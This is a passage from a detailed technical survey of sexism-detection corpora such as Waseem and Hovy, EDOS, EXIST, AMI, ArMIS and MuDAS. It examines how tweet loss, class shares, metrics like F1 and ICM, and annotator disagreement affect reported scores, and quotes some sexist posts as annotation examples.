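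Two students labelled each EXIST video, while six annotators labelled each tweet. For 2026, the organisers accept a video label only if more than one annotator chose it, so both must agree, and the standard evaluation excludes videos on which they differ. The remaining videos are presumably the clearer cases, so video scores are hard to compare with tweet scores even though the labels have the same names.

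One team at EXIST 2025 trained separate classifiers on the text, sound and images of the TikTok videos, and the text was the most informative. Most of the sexism may be verbal, but the result may also reflect the hashtag search, which finds videos by their text.

A second video corpus, MuSeD (2025), has about 11 hours of Spanish video from TikTok and BitChute, a platform with much looser moderation. Annotators judged the text, the sound and the full video separately, so researchers can identify cases where the transcript seems harmless but the video does not. They could not do this with a single label per video.

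The table below combines training, development and test sets unless it says otherwise. A dash means that no reliable figure is available.

| Corpus | Year | Language | Source | Labels | Items | Class shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues | 2019 | English | Everyday Sexism Project | 23 overlapping categories | 13,023 | all are accounts of sexism |
| Chiril and colleagues | 2020 | French | Twitter | sexist, account of sexism, not sexist | about 12,000 | – |
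| EXIST 2021 | 2021 | English, Spanish | Twitter, Gab | sexist or not; one of five types | 11,345 | sexist 49.9% |
| Guest and colleagues | 2021 | English | Reddit | misogynous or not; four kinds, with finer types | 6,567 | misogynous about 10% |
| Bajer | 2021 | Danish | Twitter, Facebook, Reddit | abusive or not; target; misogynous or not; type | about 27,900 | – |
| SWSR | 2021 | Chinese | Weibo | sexist or not; four types; individual or general target | 8,969 | sexist 34.5% |
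| EXIST 2022, new test set | 2022 | English, Spanish | Twitter | as in EXIST 2021 | 1,058 | sexist 44.9% of the 1,045 in the class counts |
| EXIST 2023 to 2025, tweets | 2023 | English, Spanish | Twitter | sexist or not; three intentions; five overlapping types | 10,034 | sexist 39.7%, not sexist 48.1%, tied 12.2%; by agreed intention: direct 59.9%, reported 20.8%, judgemental 19.3% |
| EDOS | 2023 | English | Reddit, Gab | sexist or not; four categories; eleven vectors | 20,000 | sexist 24.3%; of these derogation 46.8%, animosity 34.3%, prejudiced discussion 9.8%, threats 9.1% |
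| EXIST memes | 2024 | English, Spanish | Google Images | sexist or not; two intentions; five overlapping types | 5,037 without duplicates | – |
| EXIST videos | 2025 | English, Spanish | TikTok | as for memes | 3,198 | – |
| MuSeD | 2025 | Spanish | TikTok, BitChute | sexist or not, for text, sound and full video | about 11 hours | – |
| BiaSWE | 2025 | Swedish | Flashback forum | hate speech or not; misogynous or not; type; severity | 450 | – |
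| Gajewska | 2026 | Polish | Facebook comments on one controversy | misogyny, gender stereotyping, neutral | 867 | misogyny 43.5%, stereotyping 5.1%, neutral 51.4% |

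## Comparing corpus sizes, class shares and metrics

Waseem and Hovy counted 3,383 sexist tweets in their corpus. Jha and Mamidi reused this class, but their version had 3,378 tweets, of which they used 2,254. Samory and colleagues also reused it, with 2,866 tweets. A score on one version may not hold for another, so a researcher comparing two results should first check which posts each team used.

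### One class in several sizes

The first five missing tweets were already absent from the list Waseem and Hovy released. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, tried to repeat the original experiment and found 3,378 "sexism" labels in that list, the same number that Jha and Mamidi give. They report 16,907 tweets in the whole list, but this figure counts labels. Eight tweets are labelled both racist and sexist, so the list contains 16,899 tweets.

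The drop from 3,378 to 2,254 is mostly due to retweets. A retweet repeats another user's post under a new identifier, so ten retweets of one joke count as ten tweets. Jha and Mamidi used only unique tweets for training and testing, because a classifier trained on the same joke ten times may memorise it. Deleted tweets may account for part of the drop. In May 2017, three months before Jha and Mamidi's paper appeared, Klubička and Fernández could retrieve only 3,126 of the sexist tweets.

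Samory and colleagues do not explain their figure of 2,866. They cannot have started from Jha and Mamidi's unique tweets, because there were only 2,254 of those. They probably downloaded Waseem and Hovy's list again after more tweets had disappeared.

| Version | Sexist or hostile | All tweets | Class share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, as published | 3,383 | 16,914 | 20.0% |
| The same corpus, as released | 3,378 | 16,899 | 20.0% |
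| Klubička and Fernández, retrieved in May 2017 | 3,126 | 16,172 | 19.3% |
| Jha and Mamidi, with retweets | 3,378 | 22,142 | 15.3% |
| Jha and Mamidi, unique tweets | 2,254 | 10,095 | 22.3% |
| Samory and colleagues, before relabelling | 2,866 | 11,504 | 24.9% |

### Tweets that have disappeared

Elmas (2023) explains in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* that social media platforms often forbid researchers to share posts directly. Many researchers therefore publish only the posts' identifiers, and anyone who wants the corpus has to request each tweet from Twitter. The request fails if the author has deleted the tweet or made the account private, or if Twitter has suspended the account.

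By May 2017, 7.5% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's corpus had disappeared, compared with 3.9% of those labelled "neither". The 7.5% is based on a loss of 252 sexist tweets. Klubička and Fernández report a loss of 200, but they also report that 3,126 of the 3,378 remained, which makes it 252. The larger figure must be right, because the losses in the three classes add up to their total of 735 only if it is used.

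Later papers report much larger losses. *It's Not Just Hate* (2022) estimates that about 25% of its corpus of harmful tweets is no longer available. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports a loss of 45.6% across three corpora of hate speech and bias.

Küpfer (2024), in *Non-random Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, compared 16 collections that political scientists had published as tweet identifiers. In May 2023, an average of 78% of the tweets in ordinary collections were still available, but only 36% in collections about sensitive subjects such as hate speech, violence and disinformation. Küpfer also tried to repeat a study of violent tweets around the 2020 US election. Two years after the election, 35,552 of the study's 215,923 tweets remained, and the main results differed significantly from the original ones.

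Uneven losses also change the class share. Suppose 30% of a corpus is sexist. If the sexist tweets survive at Küpfer's rate for sensitive collections and the rest survive at the rate for ordinary ones, the sexist share falls to about 17%. Real losses within one corpus are probably less uneven, but a researcher can't assume that the surviving tweets are a fair sample.

Even the surviving tweets have been hard to get since June 2023, when Twitter, now called X, ended the academic access that Küpfer had used. Researchers now have to pay. Twitter also cut the number of tweets whose text a researcher may share from 50,000 a day to 500, and those tweets must still be online. The problem extends beyond Twitter. According to *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in Computational Social Science*, other researchers could now replicate only 26% of the studies of technology platforms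 in three general science journals.

These limits matter most for corpora that were released only as identifiers, such as Waseem and Hovy's. The AMI organisers gave participants the text of the tweets, and Kirk and colleagues published their Reddit and Gab posts in full, so those corpora do not shrink. For Waseem and Hovy's corpus, the practical option is to use an earlier saved copy, and a paper that does so should report how many tweets the copy contains.

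Missing tweets and undocumented classifier details both make an experiment harder to repeat. Klubička and Fernández got an F1 of 0.71 where Waseem and Hovy had reported 0.74, but they had to guess how the original classifier weighted its character sequences and which software it used. Either those guesses or the missing tweets could explain the difference.

### Errors that a sum exposes

Adding up the numbers in a table takes a minute and can show that one of them is wrong. *Hateminers* lists 540 misogynous and 460 other tweets in the English test set of AMI EVALITA 2018. Every misogynous tweet has exactly one behaviour and one target, so both sets of labels should add up to 540:

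- behaviours: 141 + 11 + 124 + 44 + 140 = 460
- targets: 401 + 59 = 460

The two rows are swapped. The *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* confirms this with counts of 460 misogynous tweets and 540 others. The mistake does not affect the winning accuracy of 0.704, which the organisers calculated themselves. But anyone relying on the table would think most of the test tweets were misogynous, and would miscalculate the F1 of a program that flags every tweet.

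Readers can check some reported percentages by multiplying. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* attributes 42.98% of the missing tweets to suspended accounts and reports that these are 10.60% of all tweets. But 45.60% of all tweets are missing, and 42.98% of that is 19.6%. The corresponding figures for deleted tweets and accounts are consistent, so 10.60% is probably a slip.

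When a paper's figures conflict, another source sometimes shows which is correct. Plaza and colleagues give a total of 1,044 test memes for EXIST, but their Spanish and English counts, 540 and 513, add up to 1,053. The EXIST website for 2026 also gives 1,053. It lists 3,984 training memes, down from 4,044, so the organisers must have removed all 60 duplicates from the training set.

In other cases, simple arithmetic shows that there is an error but not which figures are wrong. Kirk and colleagues examined 24 posts that annotators had labelled wrongly, and reported 17 as false negatives "(29%)" and 7 as false positives "(71%)". Since 17 is 71% of 24, either the counts or the percentages are reversed, and the paper has no third figure that would show which.

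### How the class share changes F1

A correct count matters partly because F1 depends on the class share. Take a classifier that finds 80% of the sexist posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Call the first rate r (the recall), the second f (the false positive rate) and the class share p. Then

F1 = 2rp / (rp + p + f(1 − p))

The table below applies this to 1,000 posts at five class shares. The classifier recognises each kind of post equally well in every row.

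| Class share | Where it applies | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | F1 | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | AMI EVALITA 2018, English test set | 368 | 54 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 24% | EDOS | 192 | 76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 3% | upper limit for hate speech on Twitter | 24 | 97 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 1% | higher estimate for online abuse | 8 | 99 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
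| 0.1% | lower estimate for online abuse | 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

F1 falls as sexist posts become rarer because false alarms on harmless posts come to outnumber the sexist posts. Accuracy rises slightly but is a poor guide here, since a program that flags nothing would score 0.99 when 1% of posts are sexist.

The 3% figure comes from *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021), which cites a finding that less than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful. Kirk and colleagues cite the two lowest shares, which are estimates for all abuse. Shares also vary with where people post. Klubička and Fernández cite a study of Yahoo in which 3.4% of comments on finance articles and 10.7% of comments on news articles were abusive. Sexism is only part of hate speech or abuse, so its share should be lower still.

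On a real platform the false positive rate would fall below 10%, because most posts have nothing to do with women and are easy to recognise as harmless, whereas the harmless posts in a corpus often contain the same slurs as the sexist ones. But to keep an F1 of 0.76 at a class share of 1%, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless post in 300.

Recall may also fall, because a keyword search misses sexism expressed with other words. Rahman and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by starting from a random sample of tweets. They trained several classifiers on earlier corpora, kept the tweets that at least one classifier scored as likely to be hateful, and had people label a random selection of those. Only 14.1% of the labelled tweets were hateful, compared with 31% racist or sexist in Waseem and Hovy's corpus, and existing detectors did much worse on the new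 set.

A lower class share reduces some classifiers' F1 scores more than others'. Jha and Mamidi's support vector machine and sequence-to-sequence model have fairly close F1 scores on benevolent tweets (0.80 and 0.73), but their precision differs much more (0.97 and 0.69). If benevolent tweets made up 1% of the test set instead of 7%, and both models kept their recall and false positive rate, their F1 scores would be about 0.75 and 0.35. A moderator would then have a much stronger reason to prefer the support vector machine than the published F1 scores give.

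### The official metrics

Shared tasks rank systems by different metrics, so their winning scores are on different scales.

| Shared task | What systems predict | Official metric | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI IberEval 2018, English | misogynous or not | accuracy | 0.913 |
| AMI EVALITA 2018, English | misogynous or not | accuracy | 0.704 |
| AMI EVALITA 2018, English | behaviour and target | average of two macro-F1 scores | 0.406 |
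| AMI EVALITA 2020, Italian | misogynous or not, aggressive or not | average of two macro-F1 scores | 0.741 |
| HatEval 2019, English | hateful or not | macro-F1 | 0.651 |
| EDOS 2023 | sexist or not | macro-F1 | 0.875 |
| EXIST 2025, tweets | sexist or not | ICM | 0.677 (normalised: 0.841) |
| EXIST 2025, tweets | writer's intention | ICM | 0.499 (normalised: 0.662) |

A classifier's accuracy and F1 can differ a lot on the same tweets. For example, Klubička and Fernández's copy of Waseem and Hovy's classifier has an accuracy of 0.84 but an F1 of 0.71.

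Two systems with opposite strengths can have almost the same AMI average. In the results that *Hateminers* reproduces, the organisers' baseline scores 0.342 on behaviours and 0.399 on targets, while the best Hateminers run scores 0.302 and 0.435. Their averages, which the official ranking uses, are 0.370 and 0.369. The baseline is the better choice for a researcher interested in types of misogyny, because it scores higher on behaviours.

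### How ICM works

EXIST's Information Contrast Measure (ICM), which takes the label hierarchy into account, builds on information content (IC). Rarer labels have a higher IC. A label that applies to half of the posts has an IC of 1, one that applies to a quarter has 2, and one that applies to an eighth has 3. (In general, IC is minus the base-2 logarithm of the label's share.) For each post,

ICM = 2 × IC(system's labels) + 2 × IC(correct labels) − 3 × IC(both together)

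Suppose that half of the tweets are not sexist, a quarter are direct, an eighth reported and an eighth judgemental. These shares are invented. If the correct label is "direct", the possible answers include:

- "direct": 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 − 3 × 2 = 2
- "reported": 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 − 3 × 4 = −2
- "not sexist": 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 − 3 × 3 = −3

"Reported" is penalized less than "not sexist" because it is partly correct. Both "direct" and "reported" imply "sexist", which has an IC of 1. The calculation counts this shared part only once, so their combined IC is 4 instead of 5.

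The final score is the average over all posts, and its maximum depends on the labels. In EXIST 2025 a perfect system would get 0.99 for "sexist or not" and 1.54 for intention, so the raw scores of the two tasks are not comparable. Plaza and colleagues also give a normalised score:

normalised ICM = (ICM + maximum) / (2 × maximum)

Negative results become 0. The normalised score looks like an F1 but behaves differently. Labelling every tweet "not sexist" gives a normalised ICM of 0.28 but an F1 of 0 for the sexist class.

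ICM-Soft applies the same idea to the annotators' votes. A system gives a probability for each label, and the metric compares it with the proportion of annotators who chose that label. On the yes-or-no question, one classifier by Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues scored 0.561 on ICM, 0.782 on normalised ICM, 0.784 on F1, 0.785 on ICM-Soft and 0.626 on normalised ICM-Soft. The F1 and ICM-Soft scores are close only by coincidence, since the maximum is 1 for F1 and 3.12 for ICM-Soft. The classifier came 18th in the official ranking by ICM, but it would have been ninth by F1.

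The EXIST F1 scores may also be too low, because their calculation probably includes tweets on which the annotators tied. Plaza and colleagues write that they exclude these tweets, and their ICM scores fit a test set in which 45.8% of the remaining tweets are sexist. Labelling all the remaining tweets "sexist" would give an F1 of 0.63, but the published figure is 0.57. An F1 of 0.57 is the result for all 2,076 tweets if 827 are sexist and every tied tweet counts as a false positive. If the winner, with a published F1 of 0.817, flagged half of the roughly 270 ties, its F1 on the other tweets would be about 0.89.

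### Two, four and eleven classes

Scores are hard to compare when the number of classes differs, even on the same corpus with the same metric. The best baseline that Kirk and colleagues tested on EDOS was DeBERTa, a language model they had trained further on two million unlabelled posts from Reddit and Gab.

| Classes | Test posts | Always the commonest class | Best baseline | Best system in the shared task |
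|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (sexist or not) | 4,000 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 4 (categories) | 970 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 11 (vectors) | 970 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

All scores are macro-F1. A program that always gives the same answer has an F1 of 0 for every other class, so its macro-F1 falls as classes are added. DeBERTa's 0.82 on the first task, with two classes, is about twice this program's score, and its 0.32 on the last task, with eleven classes, is ten times the program's score. The 0.82 and 0.32 therefore don't show that DeBERTa is good at the first task and bad at the last.

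If the results are compared instead by how much of the distance to a perfect score DeBERTa covers, the eleven-class result is the worst, at 29%, against 52% for four classes and 69% for two. The two corrections give opposite rankings, and there is no neutral way to choose between them.

The test posts also differ. For the four and eleven classes, Kirk and colleagues use only the 970 sexist posts, so a system never has to decide whether a post is sexist. Some vectors also have very few test posts. "Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice" has 14 but counts as much toward macro-F1 as the largest vector, which has 205. A system that finds one of the 14, with no false alarms, gains about 0.012 in macro-F1. Finding one post in the largest vector adds less than a tenth of that.

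The amount of training text also matters more with many classes. Without the two million extra posts, DeBERTa still scores 0.82 on two classes, but its score on eleven drops from 0.32 to 0.15. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the yes-or-no task is substantially easier. They are probably right, but the gap between 0.82 and 0.32 doesn't measure how much easier it is.

### Figures that a fair report needs

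A paper that reports a score on one of these corpora should give:

- the published size of the corpus, the number of posts the researchers obtained and when, and the number left after they removed retweets and other duplicates
- the number of posts with each label, separately for the training and test sets
- the treatment of posts on which annotators disagreed
- the exact metric, including which classes an F1 covers and how it averages them
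- the score of a program that always gives the commonest label in the same test set
- a confusion matrix, which shows how many posts of each class received each label from the classifier

The confusion matrix is the most useful of these when each post has one label. Readers can use it to calculate accuracy, precision, recall and every version of F1, and to estimate the scores at another class share. The matrix for fastText, Jha and Mamidi's best classifier, would have contained nine numbers.

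## How annotators apply the definitions

Waseem and Hovy report a kappa of 0.84 for their corpus, which most researchers would consider high. But when Samory and colleagues gave new annotators a sample of the tweets labeled sexist, the annotators judged only 41% of them sexist. Kappa measures agreement within one group of annotators, and another group may read the same tweets quite differently. A researcher comparing two corpora therefore needs to know who the annotators were, what they saw and how each project settled disagreements.

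*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech corpora, found that 78 of them, more than half, give no demographic information about their annotators. Most projects reduce the annotators' votes to one label per post. The survey counts 48 that use a simple majority, 27 that bring in extra annotators, 8 that hold meetings and 9 that discard disputed posts.

### Waseem and Hovy, Jha and Mamidi, and AMI

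Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves. A 25-year-old woman studying gender studies, whom they call a "non-activist feminist", then reviewed their labels. People who check someone else's work tend to let it stand, so two people labelling independently would probably have agreed less.

Sexism accounted for 85% of her disagreements with Waseem and Hovy's labels, and 98% of her changes were to "neither". For example, they had labelled the tweet "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR" sexist, but she saw no sexism in it. They write that they preferred "sexist" in many cases where the context was missing.

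The paper does not report the number of disputed tweets. If the kappa covers the whole corpus and the published labels are the ones the reviewer checked, she changed an estimated 1,200 labels, about 1,000 of them on tweets labelled "sexist" (three in ten of that class).

Three 23-year-old "non-activist feminists" checked the tweets that Jha and Mamidi had picked out as benevolent sexism. Their agreement was a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74. They saw only these tweets, so the figure doesn't show whether they could tell benevolent sexism from hostile sexism or from an ordinary compliment. Jha and Mamidi don't say what they did with tweets the three disagreed on.

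For AMI at EVALITA 2018, six experts labelled the tweets. The *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* gives agreement for each decision:

| Decision | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Misogynous or not | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Behaviour | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Target | 0.49 | 0.76 |

The organisers call the choice between behaviours "highly subjective". Dutta and colleagues also note that agreement can fall as the number of categories grows, because annotators differ in experience and values. But the Italian annotators chose from the same five behaviours and agreed much more often, so the number of categories cannot be the only cause. Classifiers also did better in Italian, perhaps partly because the Italian labels were more consistent. The best official score for behaviour and target was 0.493 in Italian, against 0.406 in English.

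### EDOS: trained women and an expert's decision

Kirk and colleagues first tried crowdworkers, whose labels were clearly worse and less consistent, and then hired 19 women with experience of labelling hate speech. Of the twelve who answered a survey about themselves, eleven were 30 or under, eleven had a university degree, and most were white. All twelve had seen other people targeted by online sexism, and seven had been targets themselves.

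Three annotators labelled each post. If they disagreed on whether it was "sexist" or "not sexist", an expert decided. For the finer categories, an expert decided only if no two annotators agreed. The experts were two of the paper's authors, both women, and the two most experienced annotators.

The finer labels depended heavily on this procedure. *Explaining Matters* (2025), a study of classifiers for EDOS, reports how often the three annotators agreed on each of the eleven vectors in the test set. Unanimous agreement was most common for casual slurs, at a third of the posts with that label, and least common for "threats of harm", at none of the 16 posts. Two of the three annotators apparently agreed on nine of those 16. The other seven would then have gone to an expert, so one person would have decided the label for almost half of that vector's test posts.

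Expert decisions don't remove every mistake. Kirk and colleagues reread 100 test posts that the ten best systems had all misclassified, and attributed 24 of the errors to the label. Annotators had trouble separating criticism of one woman from a claim about women in general. For example, "This woman is just stupid" was labelled "sexist", although the insult isn't about gender. Nine of the 24 were grey areas, where more context could have justified a different label. The error rate in the whole corpus is probably lower, because these 100 posts were unusually hard.

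### EXIST: six votes per tweet

The EXIST organisers chose annotators who varied in gender and age, and they publish every vote. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the votes on the training tweets. The English training set has 3,260 tweets, labelled by 348 people in separate groups of six. Each group labelled about 57 tweets.

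The strictest annotator called 10.5% of their tweets sexist, the most inclusive called 93% sexist, and the average was 41.8%. Most of this range must come from differences between the annotators. Some groups will have received more sexist tweets than others, but with 57 tweets each, chance would rarely move an annotator's rate by more than about 13 points.

Mohammadi and colleagues sorted the English annotators into three clusters by how they voted. On average, the 75 people in one cluster called 22% of tweets sexist, the 224 in another called 44% sexist, and the remaining 49 called 64% sexist. The clusters were not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. The researchers also cite their earlier work, in which demographic attributes explained only about 8% of the variation in sexism labels. Choosing annotators of different genders and ages may therefore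 do little to make a panel represent the range of opinion.

Agreement is lower still on the EXIST memes. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.282 for whether a meme is sexist, about 0.19 for the writer's intention, and 0.103, barely better than chance, for the type "misogyny and non-sexual violence". Memes may leave more room for interpretation than tweets because the joke often depends on how the picture and caption fit together.

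### ArMIS and MuDAS: fixed groups of three

Each annotator labelled only a few dozen tweets in EXIST but far more in two Arabic corpora, ArMIS and MuDAS, so researchers can compare individual annotators directly in those two. The same three people labelled all of ArMIS, while a separate group of three labelled each of the three dialects in MuDAS.

ArMIS has just under 1,000 tweets, labelled under the AMI guidelines by a man who calls himself conservative, a woman who calls herself moderate and a woman who calls herself liberal. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) report in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* that all three agreed on 65% of the tweets. In one tweet, the writer stops following a man for posting a clip of unveiled women, and only one of the three annotators called it sexist.

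ArMIS was designed to study how political outlook affects judgements of sexism. But it has only one annotator for each outlook, so nobody can separate the effects of the conservative annotator's politics, his gender and his individual habits.

MuDAS, a larger corpus from November 2026, contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026, *What Majority Labels Hide*). Two men and one woman from the relevant country labelled the comments in each dialect. The kappa for the whole corpus is 0.532, close to the 0.525 for ArMIS, although the three MuDAS annotators for each dialect shared a nationality and an age group (20 to 31) and followed the same detailed guidelines. The annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments.

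Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested whether carelessness caused the disagreement. They hid 450 clear cases among the comments, and every annotator labelled at least 95% of these correctly. They also showed annotators some comments twice, and on average annotators gave the same label 93% of the time (a kappa of 0.86). Annotators agreed with themselves far more than with each other, so most of the disagreement must reflect stable differences in what they count as sexist. For example, one Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of the comments sexist, while another labelled 55% sexist.

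| Corpus | Annotators | Rule for disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | the two researchers, then one reviewer | unclear; the researchers often preferred "sexist" | kappa 0.84 |
| Jha and Mamidi, benevolent tweets | the researchers, then three reviewers | not stated | Fleiss' kappa 0.74 |
| AMI EVALITA 2018, English | six experts | not stated | 0.81 misogynous, 0.45 behaviour, 0.49 target |
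| EDOS | three of 19 trained women per post | expert decides | unanimous on at most 33% of test posts for any vector |
| EXIST tweets | six per tweet, varied in gender and age | more than three votes; all votes published | English annotators match the majority on 85% of tweets |
| EXIST memes | six per meme | as for tweets | Fleiss' kappa 0.282 sexist, about 0.19 intention |
| ArMIS | one conservative man, one moderate woman, one liberal woman | all votes published | kappa 0.525 |
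| MuDAS | three native speakers per dialect | majority; all votes published | Fleiss' kappa 0.532 |

The two highest kappas in the table, excluding AMI's unnamed coefficient, come from people who reviewed labels instead of assigning their own. Ranking the corpora by agreement would therefore favor those with the weakest checks.

### A codebook from psychological scales

Samory and colleagues wanted a definition of sexism that did not depend on one research team's intuition. Psychologists have measured sexist attitudes for decades with scales, questionnaires in which people agree or disagree with statements such as "Men are better leaders than women". Samory and colleagues started from seven scales, including Glick and Fiske's inventory, and grouped the sexist statements into four categories:

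| Category | What it covers | Example, paraphrased from a scale |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural expectations | How women or men ought to behave | A woman should not seem cleverer than the man she is dating |
| Stereotypes and comparisons | How women and men supposedly differ | Men make better leaders |
| Endorsement of inequality | Accepting that inequality exists and defending it | Employers should prefer men for many jobs |
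| Denying inequality and rejecting feminism | Claiming that inequality is over, or opposing feminism | Women who ask for equality really want special favours |

These categories describe opinions, but a tweet can be sexist without stating one. Samory and colleagues therefore added a separate question about phrasing, with three possible answers: uncivil and sexist, uncivil but not sexist, and civil. "Women are inferior to men" is sexist in content only, "Basic bitch" in phrasing only, and "A slut's place is in the kitchen" in both. A tweet counts as sexist if either its content or its phrasing is sexist.

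They tested the codebook on 91 sexist statements from the scales, with five crowdworkers labelling each. At least three of the five chose the same label for 78 statements, and that label was "not sexist" for only one of them. The workers were less sure about the categories, agreeing with the researchers on nearly all statements in the first two rows of the table but on only about half of those in the last two.

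In a larger set of 764 statements, some of them not sexist, the workers' majority label matched the scales 97% of the time. Most of the 21 mismatches were statements of benevolent sexism or of sexism against men, so even with a codebook these workers sometimes failed to recognise benevolent sexism.

### Relabelling the old tweets

Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled each tweet. All lived in the United States, had a long record of approved work and had passed a test on the codebook. A tweet counted as "sexist" if at least three of the five labelled it that way.

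| Source of the tweets | Relabelled | Sexist under the new codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and Mamidi's "benevolent" | 678 | 183 (27%) |
| Waseem and Hovy's "sexist", renamed "hostile" | 678 | 278 (41%) |
| Waseem and Hovy's "neither", renamed "other" | 678 | 8 (1%) |
| New tweets containing "call me sexist, but" | 1,280 | 773 (60%) |

Randolph's kappa for the workers was 0.62 on content and 0.82 on phrasing. This measure assumes that annotators choosing at random would pick every label equally often, so it is much higher than Fleiss' kappa when a label is rare. For example, if pairs of annotators agree 90% of the time and 90% of all votes are for one of two labels, Randolph's kappa is 0.80 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.44. The 0.82 is therefore not evidence that these workers agreed more than Jha and Mamidi's reviewers did.

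The new labels have a large effect on scores. Imagine a classifier that has learned the old labels perfectly, so that it flags every "benevolent" and "hostile" tweet in the samples and no others. It flags 1,356 tweets. Under the new codebook, 183 + 278 = 461 of these are sexist, and it misses the 8 sexist tweets among the "other" ones:

precision = 461 / 1,356 = 0.34

recall = 461 / (461 + 8) = 0.98

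F1 = 2 × 0.34 × 0.98 / (0.34 + 0.98) = 0.51

A classifier that reproduced the old labels exactly would have an F1 of 1 on them. Its accuracy on the new labels would be 0.56, lower than the 0.77 for a program that never flags anything. A better classifier could not close this gap, because the two sets of labels differ on which tweets to flag.

### Why the old labels may not be wrong

Samory and colleagues write that most of the benevolent and hostile tweets "were mislabeled". Their evidence supports the weaker claim that this group of workers, using this codebook, judged most of these tweets not sexist.

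Samory and colleagues relabelled equal numbers of tweets from each class, although "other" is by far the largest class in the corpus. This sampling makes little difference to the scores. Applying their percentages to Jha and Mamidi's 10,095 unique tweets raises precision to 0.38, lowers recall to 0.93 and gives an F1 of 0.54.

Missing context probably matters more. The workers saw single tweets and could answer "can't tell without context", which did not count as sexist. Waseem and Hovy had read thousands of tweets about the same cooking show and knew how viewers treated its female contestants, so they saw a complaint about Kat, one of those contestants, as part of a campaign against her. The workers in 2020 did not know who she was.

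The codebooks also treat insults differently. In one tweet in the "hostile" class, the writer hopes that Kat gets hit by a bus. Samory and colleagues count this as uncivil but not sexist, since the tweet never mentions her gender. Waseem and Hovy thought that singling out one woman could be sexist in itself. Kate Manne describes misogyny as hostility toward women who step out of line, so on her account the tweet might well be misogynistic, depending on why the writer was angry with Kat.

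The "benevolent" tweets were also harder to label because the codebook has no category for benevolent sexism. Workers had to recognise a compliment as a stereotype or an expectation, and they had already missed some benevolent statements from the scales. The 27% may therefore be too low even by the codebook's standard.

Some of the old labels look like plain errors. The "hostile" sample includes a complaint about "useless ass people in my culture", which doesn't refer to women. The "benevolent" sample includes a woman's attack on the "insecure feminist" behind #adaywithoutwomen. That tweet rejects feminism, but it doesn't flatter or protect women.

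Disclaimers may explain other errors. In a pilot, Samory and colleagues found that annotators who saw "call me sexist, but" tended to assume that whatever followed was sexist, so they removed the phrase before the main study. Similar phrases are common in Waseem and Hovy's "sexist" class, where "call sexist whatever" is one of the most frequent three-word sequences. The original annotators saw these phrases when labeling.

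### Gender words and scale statements

Samory and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could do well on the original labels with little information about sexism. Their rule flags any tweet containing a word that refers to gender by definition, such as "mother" or "waitress". It had a macro-F1 of 73% on Jha and Mamidi's tweets with those labels. Tweets that mention women are more likely to be sexist than tweets about other subjects, but many are harmless, so a rule this crude should do badly on a good test. It does well here because the two classes are largely about different subjects.

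To make a harder test, workers were asked to remove the sexism from sexist tweets with as few changes as possible. A worker might turn "women are usually not as smart as men" into "women are usually not as tall as men". A simple classifier trained on unedited tweets had a macro-F1 of about 90% on similar tweets, but below 70% when the edited versions replaced the non-sexist tweets in the test set.

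The statements from the scales were even harder to classify. A classifier trained on the old labels scored 42% on them, below the roughly 50% that random guessing would score on a balanced test. The best classifier trained on a mixture of all the sources, including edited tweets, scored 63%. Training on the scale statements themselves raised this only to 72%.

Samory and colleagues conclude that the scale statements are inherently hard to classify. Part of the reason may be the small amount of training text, since a balanced set could contain at most 456 statements. Questionnaire statements are also very different from tweets. But the 42% shows that a classifier can do well on the old corpus without being able to recognise the beliefs that psychologists call sexist.

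### A relabelling that found more sexism

New annotators can also label more posts as sexist than the original annotators did. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, gave 43 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom parts of the original instructions and 1,600 posts to label, 1,200 from EDOS and 400 from Guest and colleagues' Reddit corpus. By majority vote, the crowdworkers labelled 406 of the EDOS posts as sexist, compared with 299 in the original labels, and 97 of the Reddit posts as misogynous, compared with 47.

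These new labels deserve less trust than the old ones. The workers' agreement was 0.02 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for missing votes, so they agreed barely more than chance would predict. Random mistakes make a rare label more common, because there are more harmless posts to mislabel than sexist ones, and that alone could explain the increase. The workers in Samory and colleagues' study had to pass a test on the codebook first, which may be why they agreed much more.

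Jiang and colleagues had each worker fill in three short questionnaires about their attitudes. Workers who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism were more likely to call a post sexist. Those who scored high on social dominance (support for hierarchies between groups) or hostile neosexism (resentment of women's demands for equality) were less likely to. Men and women did not differ significantly after a correction for multiple tests. These results are tentative because the study had only 43 workers, and those with the highest authoritarianism scores did not differ significantly from those with moderate scores.

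### Should a corpus keep the disagreement?

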